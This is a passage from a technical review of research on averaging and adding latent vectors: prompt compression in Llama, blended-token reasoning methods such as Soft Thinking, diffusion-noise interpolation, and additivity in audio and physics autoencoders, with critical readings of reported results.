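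Their main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B in its chat version, which remains unchanged. The model processes an instruction such as "Given a country, return its capital" up to layer 12, which gives one vector hᵢ of 4,096 numbers per token. A small network M looks at each vector separately and assigns it a weight. The compressed prompt is

v = M(h₁)h₁ + … + M(hₙ)hₙ.

In a new run, the model receives only a placeholder character and the word "Italy". The vector v replaces the placeholder's latent vector at layer 2, and the remaining layers run as usual. Training adjusts only M, to make the correct answer more likely. The weights don't have to be positive or add up to 1, so v is not strictly an average.

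For comparison, Ardoin and colleagues trained a small transformer that reads all the token vectors and can output any vector. They trained both compressors on eight tasks, including capitals, currencies, antonyms and the dates of events, then tested them on the same tasks with new wordings and new words. A harder test used three other tasks: translation from French to English, chemical symbols and the addition of small numbers.

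| What the model receives | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 32.6% | 34.0% | 18.5% |
| Vector from trained transformer | 88.9% | 70.6% | 43.9% |
| Weighted sum | 89.2% | 85.4% | 63.0% |
| Full instruction | 85.8% | 86.9% | 95.0% |

The weighted sum preserved 97% of the instruction's benefit on familiar tasks but only 58% on unseen ones. The main result, a loss of less than two percentage points, therefore applies only to tasks the weighting network had already learned. Both compressors also beat the full instruction on the training data, so they must have learned something about the tasks that the instructions did not provide.

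The scoring was generous, counting an answer as correct if the target appeared anywhere in the model's output, regardless of capitalization. A model that repeated "France" would get credit for the country code "FR", and one that repeated "hydrogen" would get credit for the symbol "H". The same rule applies to every row of the table, so it doesn't explain why the weighted sum beat the transformer, but it may explain part of the 34% accuracy without any instruction.

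ARC-Easy, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, is a better test of whether the sum can preserve varied content, because the compressor can't succeed by recognizing one of eight familiar tasks. Ardoin and colleagues compressed each question and left the four answer choices as text. On new questions, the weighted sum reached 77% accuracy and the transformer 48%, compared with 25% for guessing. On the training questions, they reached 93% and 87%. But the model may need only a small part of each question. For example, the word "magnet" is enough to pick an iron nail over a wooden spoon, a plastic cup and a glass bottle.

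### Weights set by hand

Ardoin and colleagues also tried weights that involved no training, the closest they came to untrained averaging. They used the base version of the model (before its training for chat) and a single instruction, "Give me the capital city of a country I name:". One set of weights increased with each token's position in the prompt. Another gave equal weight to the tokens for "capital", "city" and the final colon, and no weight to the rest.

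| Weights | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| Increasing with position | 56.4% |
| Three selected tokens, equal weights | 80.2% |
| Both combined | 85.1% |

Ardoin and colleagues rescaled each sum to a fixed length before inserting it, so the version with three tokens is equivalent to a plain average of three latent vectors. In the combined version, those three tokens still have about 81% of the total weight, if every word is one token. They didn't test a uniform average of all the tokens. They also didn't report how well the colon's vector works alone, although Hendel and colleagues had shown that the last token's vector can be sufficient.

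The result was also fragile. Ardoin and colleagues chose the tokens by hand for this instruction and measured accuracy on the training data. In the chat version of the model, the same method scored only about 5.9%.

The fixed length was 100,000, far greater than that of a typical latent vector. As in Zeng and Tan's experiments with very long vectors, this may have kept later layers from changing the content much. Each layer of Llama rescales its input before using it, so the layers after layer 12 would have received almost the same direction that layer 12 originally produced.

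This matters for another of the paper's conclusions. Vectors from middle layers worked best when inserted at early layers, and Ardoin and colleagues take this as a sign that different layers encode information in compatible ways. But a very long vector inserted at layer 2 is still nearly unchanged at the layers that normally use such vectors, so it may work even if the early layers can't use it. It is unclear whether this also explains the main results, because the paper doesn't report the length of the learned sums.

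### Does a successful sum show linearity?

Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the weighted sum's success is new evidence that language models represent information linearly. Part of their argument is that it beat a more flexible compressor, but that compressor may have been too small. The paper's main text gives the size of its internal vectors as 64 numbers, while the list of training settings gives 512. If 64 is correct, the compressor has to reduce the whole prompt to 64 numbers before expanding them to 4,096. The weighting network has about 11 million trainable parameters, probably around ten times as many as a transformer of that width, and the vectors it weights keep their full size.

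The two compressors were also trained differently. Both went through the data five times, but the transformer processed 16 examples per step and the weighting network 8, so the transformer took half as many steps. Only the weighted sum used mean-centring, which usually means subtracting the average vector to remove the component that all vectors share.

Even a fair comparison would mainly measure how well each compressor generalizes. The transformer did well on its training data, so it could find vectors that worked. But it had to learn from few examples which vectors the model can use, while the weighted sum could only combine vectors that the model had produced itself. This restriction helps whether or not the information adds up linearly. Copying the vector of one well-chosen token would be even more restrictive and might work nearly as well.

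The learned weights make this plausible. Ardoin and colleagues wrote 100 versions of the question "What is the industry this company operates in?". In 85% of them, the highest weight went to "industry", "field" or "sector", and in another 10% to the final punctuation mark. By layer 12, the vector for each of these tokens can already contain information about the text before it, so the vector for the final punctuation mark can contain information about the whole question. The sum therefore combines partial summaries of the prompt rather than separate pieces of it. Keeping only the vector with the highest weight and measuring how much accuracy falls would test whether the addition matters.

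The compression is also nonlinear as a whole, because the weights depend on the vectors they multiply. Golden's exact matrices for a single text had the same limitation.

The prompts were also short. By the earlier estimate for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each vector stands out from the noise by a factor of about 20 in an average of ten vectors, but by a factor of only about 2 in an average of 1,000. Ardoin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the method works for long prompts or for tasks that require reasoning.

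A single vector can hold far more than these prompts if training optimizes its numbers directly. In another experiment, Ardoin and colleagues trained one vector to make the model perform up to nine tasks, with a number in the query selecting the task, and found no clear loss of accuracy. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained single input vectors from which an unchanged language model could reproduce long passages. Mezentsev and Oseledets found in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) that two trained vectors are enough for a model to produce hundreds of correct tokens in one step, and that many different vectors can encode the same text. These results show how much information a model can extract from one position, but the trained vectors don't have to be sums of other vectors.

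### Adding vectors from different tasks

A more direct test of additivity is to extract vectors from separate tasks and see whether their sum produces a combined task. Todd and colleagues did this with lists of words. For example, they tried to obtain a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list" from

copy the last item + capital of the first item − copy the first item.

This has the same form as king − man + woman. The coefficients add up to 1, so any component that all three vectors share enters the result only once, as it would in an average.

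| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples | Its own function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalize the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector did better than the task's own function vector on seven of eight tasks, and better than ten examples on three. On most of the other five, it did far worse than the examples. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) report similar additivity in models that process both images and text, where adding the vectors of simpler tasks approximates the vector for a complex visual task.

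These sums are better evidence of additivity than a compressed prompt is, because their parts come from separate runs of the model. They still don't show that the layers reading the vectors are linear. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work well when added in early or middle layers but have much less effect in late ones. They infer that the vectors trigger nonlinear computations in the later layers instead of acting directly on the output.

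## Feeding a language model a blend of several possible next words

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one, and that token's input embedding becomes the next input. The alternatives are then lost. Instead of picking one token, we can feed back the average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

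v = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its input embedding. This needs no training, and the candidates are different words, not near-copies. It therefore directly tests whether an ordinary language model can carry several continuations at once.

### A step with two candidates

Suppose a model is calculating 43 × 34 and has written "multiply 43 by". It gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "30" a probability of 0.4. If their embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, the probability-weighted blend has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with "4" and 0.55 with "30", so it clearly contains both.

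The model would write 172 with a probability of 0.9 after "4" alone, and 1,290 with the same probability after "30" alone. (For simplicity, each number is one token.) If the model processed the blend linearly, it would give 172 a probability of 0.54 and 1,290 a probability of 0.36. If it used only the likelier candidate, it would give 172 a probability of 0.9 and 1,290 almost none. It could solve the problem either way, so we can't tell from a correct answer how it processed the blend.

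*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) justifies the method by assuming linearity. The exact probability of an answer is the average of its probabilities after each candidate word. The paper approximates this average by the answer's probability after a blend of the candidates, which amounts to assuming that the error from curvature is negligible, even when the words are unrelated.

Repeating the approximation at every step adds another problem. If the next blend contains 172 and 1,290 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, nothing records that 172 belongs with "4". A model that was linear in each blend separately would give 48% of the total weight to the two mismatched pairs.

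### Soft Thinking

Soft Thinking uses blends only while the model reasons, and the model writes its final answer in ordinary tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three reasoning models, using four sets of mathematics and science questions and three sets of programming tasks. The last column compares the average length of correct solutions.

| Model | Tasks | Ordinary tokens | Soft Thinking | Reduction in length |
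|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Mathematics and science | 83.8% | 86.3% | 12% |
| QwQ-32B | Programming | 85.7% | 86.2% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Mathematics and science | 81.3% | 83.0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Programming | 83.2% | 84.1% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Mathematics and science | 81.3% | 82.4% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Programming | 83.1% | 83.8% | 16% |

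The largest gain is 2.5 points, and about two thirds of it comes from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues also tried 16 versions of their stopping rule and reported the best results, which favours Soft Thinking.

The stopping rule, called Cold Stop, ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for long enough. It measures uncertainty by the entropy

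H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. When the entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of steps (between 128 and 1,024), the software inserts the token that ends the reasoning. With a threshold of 0.1, a step with two candidates counts as confident if the likelier one has a probability of at least about 98%.

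Without Cold Stop, blending made QwQ-32B less accurate than ordinary tokens did. On AIME, the model scored 73.3% with blending alone, 76.9% with ordinary tokens and 83.3% with blending and Cold Stop. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the figures were 57.0%, 62.0% and 62.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that models can start repeating themselves because they never saw blends in training. Cold Stop cuts this repetition short.

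*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) repeated part of the experiment and found no gain in accuracy. On 500 mathematics problems, QwQ-32B scored 97.1% with ordinary tokens and 96.8% with Soft Thinking and Cold Stop. On AIME, it scored 77.3% with ordinary tokens and about 76% with Soft Thinking. Reasoning with Soft Thinking was still 6% to 12% shorter. Cold Stop made almost no difference to ordinary reasoning, so it seems mainly to repair a problem that blending causes.

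### Mixture of Inputs

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, proposed a more cautious method called Mixture of Inputs. The software still picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and then mixes a little of the other candidates into its embedding. The weight of token i is

wᵢ = (Hpᵢ + (β + 1 − H)yᵢ)/(β + 1),

where yᵢ is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others, and β is a setting. H is again the entropy, but divided by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

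This division makes H small. QwQ-32B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give H = 0.056. With β = 1, the chosen token has a weight of at least 98%. Even with ten equally likely candidates, its weight is about 91%.

The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks covering competition mathematics, number puzzles, science and programming. The plain blend weights each possible next word by its probability, like Soft Thinking without Cold Stop.

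| Model | Ordinary tokens | Plain blend | Mixture of Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.9% | 61.0% | 74.2% |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 53.1% | 47.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.1% | 41.4% | 41.7% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.3% | 47.9% | 60.3% |

Mixture of Inputs improved 15 of the 16 individual results, by 1.8 points on average, and slowed generation by about 4%. It needs no special stopping rule because it still produces an ordinary token at every step. On two of the benchmarks, Zhuang and colleagues chose the best of 72 settings for their method but the best of 12 for ordinary tokens. But the method's average over all settings was also better in almost every case, so the larger search doesn't fully explain the gain.

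They also averaged whole instructions. For sentiment classification, they stretched the embeddings of up to 96 differently worded prompts to the same length and averaged them position by position. Average accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher than with a randomly chosen prompt. But each input also included ten worked examples, which may have been enough to convey the task without the averaged instruction.

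### Do later layers follow every candidate?

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argued that language models follow only the most likely token in a blend. They recorded nearly a million reasoning steps of QwQ-32B on AIME problems. At steps with a blended input, they ran the model with the blend, with its most likely token alone, and with its second most likely token alone. The predictions from the blend were almost the same as those from the most likely token, and usually very different from those from the second.

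This result alone does not rule out a linear reader, because most blends are very uneven. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.18 for QwQ-32B's blends, which corresponds to two candidates weighted about 95% and 5%. A linear reader would also give nearly the same prediction for such a blend as for its main token.

Wu and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. They selected steps where the two most likely tokens led to different continuations, and blended those tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens, which turns earlier layers' vectors into predictions by applying the model's final output step to them. At each layer, they checked how many of the top five predictions for each token alone were also in the top ten for the blend.

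Over the first two or three layers, the overlap rose for both tokens. After that, the overlap with the first token's predictions rose to 100%, while the overlap with the second token's fell, though not to zero, because the two tokens shared some predictions. The later layers had therefore largely discarded the second token, which made up 40% of the input. This fits Janiak and colleagues' finding that blending the vectors of two dissimilar prompts mostly produces the output of the nearer prompt.

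If a model follows the most likely token at every step, its reasoning resembles greedy decoding, which always picks that token. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the most likely tokens in Soft Thinking matched greedily decoded text much more closely than text from ordinary random sampling did. They call this a feedback loop because each step reinforces the path that was already most probable.

### Why randomness helps

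Wu and colleagues broke this loop by changing the weights at random before blending:

wᵢ is proportional to exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ),

where each gᵢ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and τ controls how even the blend is. With this type of noise, each token gets the largest weight exactly as often as its probability. In the example, "30" would dominate 40% of the time instead of never. If the random numbers are 0.2 for "4" and 1.5 for "30", and τ is 0.5, the weights become 0.14 and 0.86.

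The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, recalculated from the individual scores because some of the paper's averages don't match them. The blends were used without Cold Stop.

| Model | Greedy | Random sampling | Blend | Blend with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6% | 78.5% | 71.5% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.6% |
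| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.8% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 84.6% |

For the DeepSeek model, adding noise raised the blend's score by 8 points, but ordinary sampling accounts for 7 of them. Most of the improvement therefore comes from restoring the randomness that blending had removed. The other candidates in the noisy blend may add the remaining 1 to 2 points.

### Training models on blends

Noise also makes it possible to train on blends by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *Multiplex Thinking*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled three tokens at each step and fed a blend of their embeddings back into the model. They compared this with ordinary tokens on six mathematics benchmarks, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

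| Input during reasoning | Without further training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Blend of three sampled tokens | 40.5% | 41.6% |

Blending without training scored 4.7 points higher than ordinary tokens, and training on blends added only 1.1 points. But all answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for such problems, and blending made the reasoning shorter. When Tang and colleagues raised the limit for ordinary tokens to 5,120, accuracy rose to 39.6%. Most of the advantage of untrained blending may therefore come from finishing within the limit.

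Other studies found smaller differences. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on blends with added noise. These models did about as well as models trained on ordinary tokens when given one attempt per problem, and solved more problems when given 32. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained with Gumbel noise and report average gains of 0.13 points for one attempt and 2.19 points for 32.

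Butt and colleagues' models did best when they were trained on blends and then solved new problems using ordinary tokens. Models trained on ordinary tokens did no better when they used blends at test time. In these experiments, blending was apparently more useful for keeping the models' solutions varied during training than as a way to reason.

### Continuous thoughts

Coconut, a related method, feeds the model's last latent vector back as the next input without converting it to token probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, which was not trained for it, the model solved no problems on AIME or LiveCodeBench. Blends of token embeddings, by contrast, stay close to the inputs the model was trained on.

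There are theoretical reasons to expect more from trained models. Butt and colleagues cite a proof that a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts can search a network of n points in a number of steps proportional to n, compared with n² for ordinary tokens. It does so by keeping several paths in one vector. (These papers call this superposition, which here means holding several candidate answers, not storing more features than dimensions.)

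Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using logic puzzles with invented words. A puzzle might state that all blims are tocks, all tocks are fenners and Sam is a blim, then ask whether Sam is a fenner or a rudd. The researchers fine-tuned four existing language models with Coconut, and the models answered 93% to 100% of the puzzles correctly. Removing the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, because the models had learned to find the answer directly from the question.

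Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them. At intermediate steps, its thoughts gave most weight to the correct next word but also substantial weight to other words reachable from the same point. A transformer can therefore learn to use several candidates at once. Width mattered more than depth in models with about 15 million parameters. A two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers scored 96%, while a twelve-layer model with vectors of 320 numbers scored 72%. Wider vectors can hold a larger number of nearly perpendicular directions, which may explain the difference.

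Results for fine-tuned models are mixed. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that removing a single continuous step can change a model's answer, so some models use these steps. But a model can use them without following several lines of reasoning at once. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Coconut and a similar method did not benefit from training on several valid solutions to each problem.

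### When no candidate dominates

A linear reader and one that follows a single candidate should differ most clearly when the candidates are weighted equally. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the language model Pythia-1B equal blends of randomly chosen tokens. A linear reader would spread its predictions over the continuations of all of them. In the last layers, Pythia's predictions instead concentrated on a few tokens. This concentration developed gradually during training and did not occur in a version of the model with random weights. They attribute it to next-token prediction, which rewards a model for committing to one token.

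Equal blends also harm reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the plain average of its five most likely tokens at every step, accuracy fell to 6.7% on AIME and 7.5% on LiveCodeBench. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the three most likely tokens on their easier mathematics problems, accuracy fell only from 97.1% to 94.0%, but the reasoning became 25% longer. In single steps, the model's middle layers had processed equal blends much like the most likely token, but small differences may add up over thousands of steps.

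Tang and colleagues, however, found that a plain average of three sampled tokens worked about as well as a weighted one, probably because sampling often picks the same token three times. If one token has a probability of 95%, all three samples will be that token 86% of the time, and their average will be its ordinary embedding. A plain average of the five most likely tokens always mixes five different tokens, so even when the model is almost certain, four fifths of the average comes from tokens it would hardly ever choose.

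Blending without additional training therefore seems to work mainly because one token usually supplies nearly all of the input and the later layers suppress much of the rest. A network that processed averages linearly would preserve the second candidate in a 60–40 blend, but QwQ-32B largely discarded it. So if a model keeps reasoning well with blended inputs, that is weak evidence that it can use an average.

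## Averaging the latent vectors of image, sound and physics models

A classifier or a similarity search reduces a latent vector to a few scores, so much of the damage from averaging can go unnoticed. Generative models and autoencoders turn the vector into a complete image, recording or physical field, where a failed average is easy to see or hear.

### Why averaged noise fails in image generators

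A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In the deterministic version, the same starting noise and text prompt always produce the same picture, so the noise serves as the picture's latent vector. Researchers can find the noise vector of an existing photograph by running the steps backwards, which is called inversion.

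Each number in the noise is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared norm of d such numbers is close to d, so the norm is close to √d. The standard deviation of the norm is about 0.7 however large d is. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* that the noise in Stable Diffusion has 16,384 numbers, so its norm is about 128. Practically every draw has a norm between 125 and 131.

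If we average two independent draws, each number has a variance of ½, and the norm falls to √(16,384/2), or about 90.5. Perpendicular vectors ordinarily shrink like this when averaged, but here the average ends up more than 50 standard deviations below the norms used in training. The resulting pictures are typically flat or consist of noise.

To test the effect of length alone, Samuel and colleagues lengthened and shortened a noise vector without changing its direction. The pictures got worse as the norm moved further above or below 128. A linear decoder would only have made the same picture stronger or fainter.

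### Restoring the expected distribution

Spherical interpolation avoids the shrinkage by moving from one vector to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. If θ is the angle between x₁ and x₂, the point with weight w on x₁ is

(sin(wθ)x₁ + sin((1 − w)θ)x₂)/sin θ.

Two independent noise vectors are almost exactly perpendicular, so the midpoint gives each a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5, which keeps the norm at 128. The formula covers only two vectors. For larger groups, Samuel and colleagues search numerically for a central vector connected to all the others by paths whose points have likely norms.

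A simpler solution comes from Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*. If x₁ to xₙ are independent noise vectors, each number in w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ has a variance of w₁² + … + wₙ². Dividing by the square root of this variance gives

z = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)/√(w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which has exactly the same distribution as a fresh noise vector. For a plain average of n vectors, the method amounts to multiplying by √n. The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the formula also works for sums, differences and coordinates in a plane through several latents.

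Bodin and colleagues compared the methods on a later version of Stable Diffusion, with 50 photographs from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They inverted the photographs into noise vectors, combined the vectors within each class, and generated pictures from the results. They used an image classifier to check whether each picture still showed the right class. The image error (FID) measures how much the generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

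| Method | Between two photographs: accuracy | Image error | Average of 3 to 25: accuracy | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.9% | 199 | 0.3% | 310 |
| Spherical interpolation | 64.6% | 42.6 | – | – |
| Numerical search | 62.1% | 46.0 | 44.0% | 93.0 |
| Average rescaled to the most likely norm | – | – | 44.6% | 88.4 |
| Division by √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) | 67.4% | 38.9 | 46.3% | 87.7 |

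Nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the length, and the method of correction matters much less. The numerical search took 30 seconds per pair, and the closed formula took 6 milliseconds.

For perpendicular vectors, spherical interpolation and the new formula give the same midpoint. The 2.8-point difference between them may come partly from the other positions tested. A quarter of the way along, the new formula gives the two vectors weights of 0.95 and 0.32, compared with 0.92 and 0.38 for spherical interpolation. The new formula therefore stays closer to one of the original photographs, which should make the class easier to recognize.

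### What a plausible picture proves

A latent vector of the most likely length can still produce no recognizable picture, as Bodin and colleagues found when they gave the model a vector of identical numbers. They propose testing whether the numbers in a latent vector follow a normal distribution. Some vectors obtained by inverting photographs failed this test even though they reproduced the photographs accurately. Interpolating such vectors often gave poor results, and the interpolated vectors usually had the same defect.

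A vector that passes the test is usable by the model, but the resulting picture may not combine the originals. In the comparison above, the class name served as the prompt during inversion. If it was also the prompt during generation, it specified what to draw, and the accuracy mainly measures whether the noise was usable. Bodin and colleagues found that, with an empty prompt, the pictures between two photographs were still realistic but not necessarily related to either one. As with Tortoise's blended voices, the realism of an output is weak evidence that it lies between the inputs.

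The number of inversion steps also affects the result. Bodin and colleagues normally used 400. When they used a single step in each direction, every photograph was reconstructed perfectly, but interpolating between two of them gave a double exposure, as a linear decoder would. The plain averages made this way were useless as pictures, but the classifier recognized the class in 42% of them, compared with 0.3% of those made with 400 steps. The numerical search did best in this setting, with 58%. Bodin and colleagues suspect that Samuel and colleagues used very few steps, which would explain why the search did better than spherical interpolation in the earlier paper.

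Averages of 10 or 25 photographs were often blurry or distorted with every method. For the new formula, this may be partly because it assumes the vectors are independent. When there are many vectors, even a small correlation makes the result noticeably too long. With 25 vectors and an average cosine of 0.05, it would be 48% too long. But length can't be the whole explanation, because averages rescaled to the most likely norm have the right length and were often blurry or distorted too.

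### Blending pictures inside an autoencoder

Most current image generators remove noise in the latent space of an autoencoder, then decode the result into pixels. These latent vectors describe a picture much more directly than the starting noise does. When people replace part of a picture, the software commonly shrinks the mask marking that area to the size of the latents and uses it to blend the latents of the old and new pictures. At soft edges, it takes a weighted average of the two.

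Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, compared blending latents with blending pixels, using the autoencoder of the image generator FLUX. Latent blending produced halos, blocky edges and colour shifts, some of them far from the mask. They also encoded the correct, pixel-blended pictures and worked out what weights would have produced those latents. The weights had to lie outside the range from 0 to 1 at more than half of the latent positions. For example, a latent value might be 1 for one picture, 2 for the other and 2.5 for their blend, which no average of 1 and 2 can give.

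A small network trained to combine the latents reduced errors around the edges by up to 53%. It computes a separate weight for each number in the latents, then adds a correction that can move the result off the line between the two latents.

Only part of this evidence concerns linearity. Each position in the latent grid corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, but the encoder computes it from an area 217 pixels wide, even without its attention step, and the decoder also spreads information widely. A linear decoder with this spread would also produce halos at the edge of a sharp mask. A cleaner test would average two whole pictures with the same weight everywhere, since a linear decoder would then return exactly the average of their pixels.

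### How additive sound encoders are

Sound is an obvious place to test whether latent vectors add, because mixing recordings adds their waveforms. Hawley and Tackett (2024), in *Operational Latent Spaces*, took songs with separate instrument and voice tracks and encoded the tracks and the full mixes with VGGish and CLAP, two pretrained sound encoders. When they plotted the vectors in two dimensions, the sums of the tracks' vectors lay far from the vectors of the mixes.

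The plots don't quantify the error. Part of the gap comes from the summing itself, because the tracks' vectors lay close together and so probably share a large component, which the sum counts once for every track.

A later test removes the shared component by subtraction. Chen, Steers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations*, added the same synthetic sounds T to two different scenes, A and C, and compared the changes in their vectors:

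cos(f(A + T) − f(A), f(C + T) − f(C)).

Anything common to all vectors cancels, so an additive encoder scores 1 even if it adds a constant to every vector. Random vectors score about 0. Across 2,000 such comparisons, seven pretrained encoders had average scores between 0.26 and 0.41, with CLAP at 0.39. Adding a sound therefore moves the vector in a partly consistent direction, but the direction depends heavily on what else is playing. Simple downsampling, which keeps a coarser version of the waveform, scored 1.00 because it is linear, although it does nothing to identify the sounds.

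*Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?* (Xue, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested real recordings with much the same method that Guo and colleagues had applied to sentences, fitting one vector for each type of sound, such as speech or birdsong. On a collection with 1,289 combinations, the predicted CLAP vectors for new combinations had a cosine similarity of 0.67 to the true vectors, compared with 0.27 for shuffled labels.

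However, reusing the vectors of known combinations with similar labels gave 0.61, so addition contributed only a little more. For HuBERT, an encoder trained on speech, the cosine was 0.96, but it was also 0.96 with shuffled labels, because the vectors again shared a large component that made the cosine high even when the labels were wrong.

### Teaching an audio autoencoder to add

Torres and colleagues trained a music autoencoder directly for additivity. It compresses sound by a factor of 64, and its decoder uses a latent vector to turn random noise into the encoded sound in one step. To encourage additivity, they changed only the examples given to the decoder during training and kept the architecture and loss function the same.

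During training, the decoder receives either a latent vector multiplied by a random factor or the average of two recordings' vectors, and has to restore the rescaled or mixed sound. The factors initially lie between 0 and 3, and their range narrows towards 1 as training proceeds. The decoder gets no other information about how loud the sound should be, so it has to infer the volume from the vector's length.

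Half of each training batch consists of mixes. The encoder learns at the same time, so it can adjust its vectors to make their averages easier to decode.

The table compares the result with the autoencoder retrained without this treatment. Encoder errors are relative to the length of the target vector, and the other rows give the distance between the spectra of two sounds. Lower is better in every row.

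| Measure | Ordinary training | With scaled and averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder error, adding instruments | 2.73 | 0.60 |
| Encoder error, changing the volume | 8.52 | 0.69 |
| Decoder distance, adding instruments | 5.21 | 0.99 |
| Decoder distance, changing the volume | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| Reconstruction of ordinary music | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Separated bass | 39.56 | 1.58 |
| Separated drums | 12.26 | 1.16 |
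| Separated vocals | 3.49 | 1.23 |
| Separated other instruments | 5.30 | 1.21 |

The ordinary encoder seems to store volume very differently from the length of its vector. An encoder that ignored volume would have an error of 9 for a recording played at a tenth of its original volume, because its vector would be ten times too long.

After the new training, the sum of the instruments' vectors still differs from the mix's vector by 60% of the mix vector's length. But the decoded sum differs from the decoded mix by 0.99, about as much as compression alone changes the mix (1.00), so the decoder must be insensitive to much of the remaining difference between the vectors.

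To separate an instrument s, Torres and colleagues decoded

f(mix) − f(mix without s).

Isolating an instrument by subtracting latent vectors requires a recording of everything except that instrument, so it is a test of the latent space and not a practical way to separate music. The test is demanding because training never included subtraction. The spectra of the results are similar to those of the real instruments. The waveforms match poorly, but so do those of the model's ordinary reconstructions, because the model never learned to recover the exact timing of the sound waves.

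Averaging alone lowered the encoder's error for added instruments to 1.42, and scaling alone lowered it to 2.07. Scaling helped the decoder much more than averaging did, as the earlier comparison showed. Each also improved separation by itself, but the two together did far better for every instrument.

Additivity was therefore largely absent after ordinary training, and training the model to have it barely reduced sound quality. Torres and colleagues trained their model from scratch, which took about eight days on one graphics processor, so it is unclear whether briefly training an existing model further would also work. The method also requires a correct output for every average, which exists for recordings but not for photographs.

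### Additivity error as a function of distance

*Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning* (Mousavi, Lingsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how the error depends on the distance between the vectors, which a single additivity score does not show. Its autoencoder, Daedalus, compresses physical fields, which are quantities that vary over space, such as the velocity of a fluid. Daedalus cuts a field into pieces and describes the shape of each piece with a vector of 128 numbers. These vectors all have the same length, so only their direction matters. It stores each piece's position, size and range of values separately. Daedalus was trained to reconstruct artificial wave patterns, and its training included no averages.

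The measurement uses vectors for single pieces:

1. Construct two latent vectors with a chosen angle θ between them. Scaled to length 1, they are √(2(1 − cos θ)) apart.
2. Add the vectors, restore the standard length and decode the result.
3. Decode the two vectors separately and average the two fields point by point. Rescale the average to the decoder's normal range, from −1 to 1.
4. Compute the difference between the two results relative to their size. This is the additivity error.
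5. Repeat this for 60 pairs at each of many distances, and plot the median error against distance.

The error is near zero for vectors that point in almost the same direction and grows smoothly as their directions diverge. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the space is locally linear and globally curved.

To repeat the measurement on another model, we would have to adapt two steps. Every direction in Daedalus's latent space decodes to a valid field, so the researchers could construct their vectors freely. In other models, artificial vectors may behave differently from natural ones, as Finlayson and colleagues found for language models, so it is safer to encode many real inputs and group the pairs by distance. The rescaling in the third step is needed only if the decoder's output has a fixed range. Otherwise, the target is the plain average of the two outputs.

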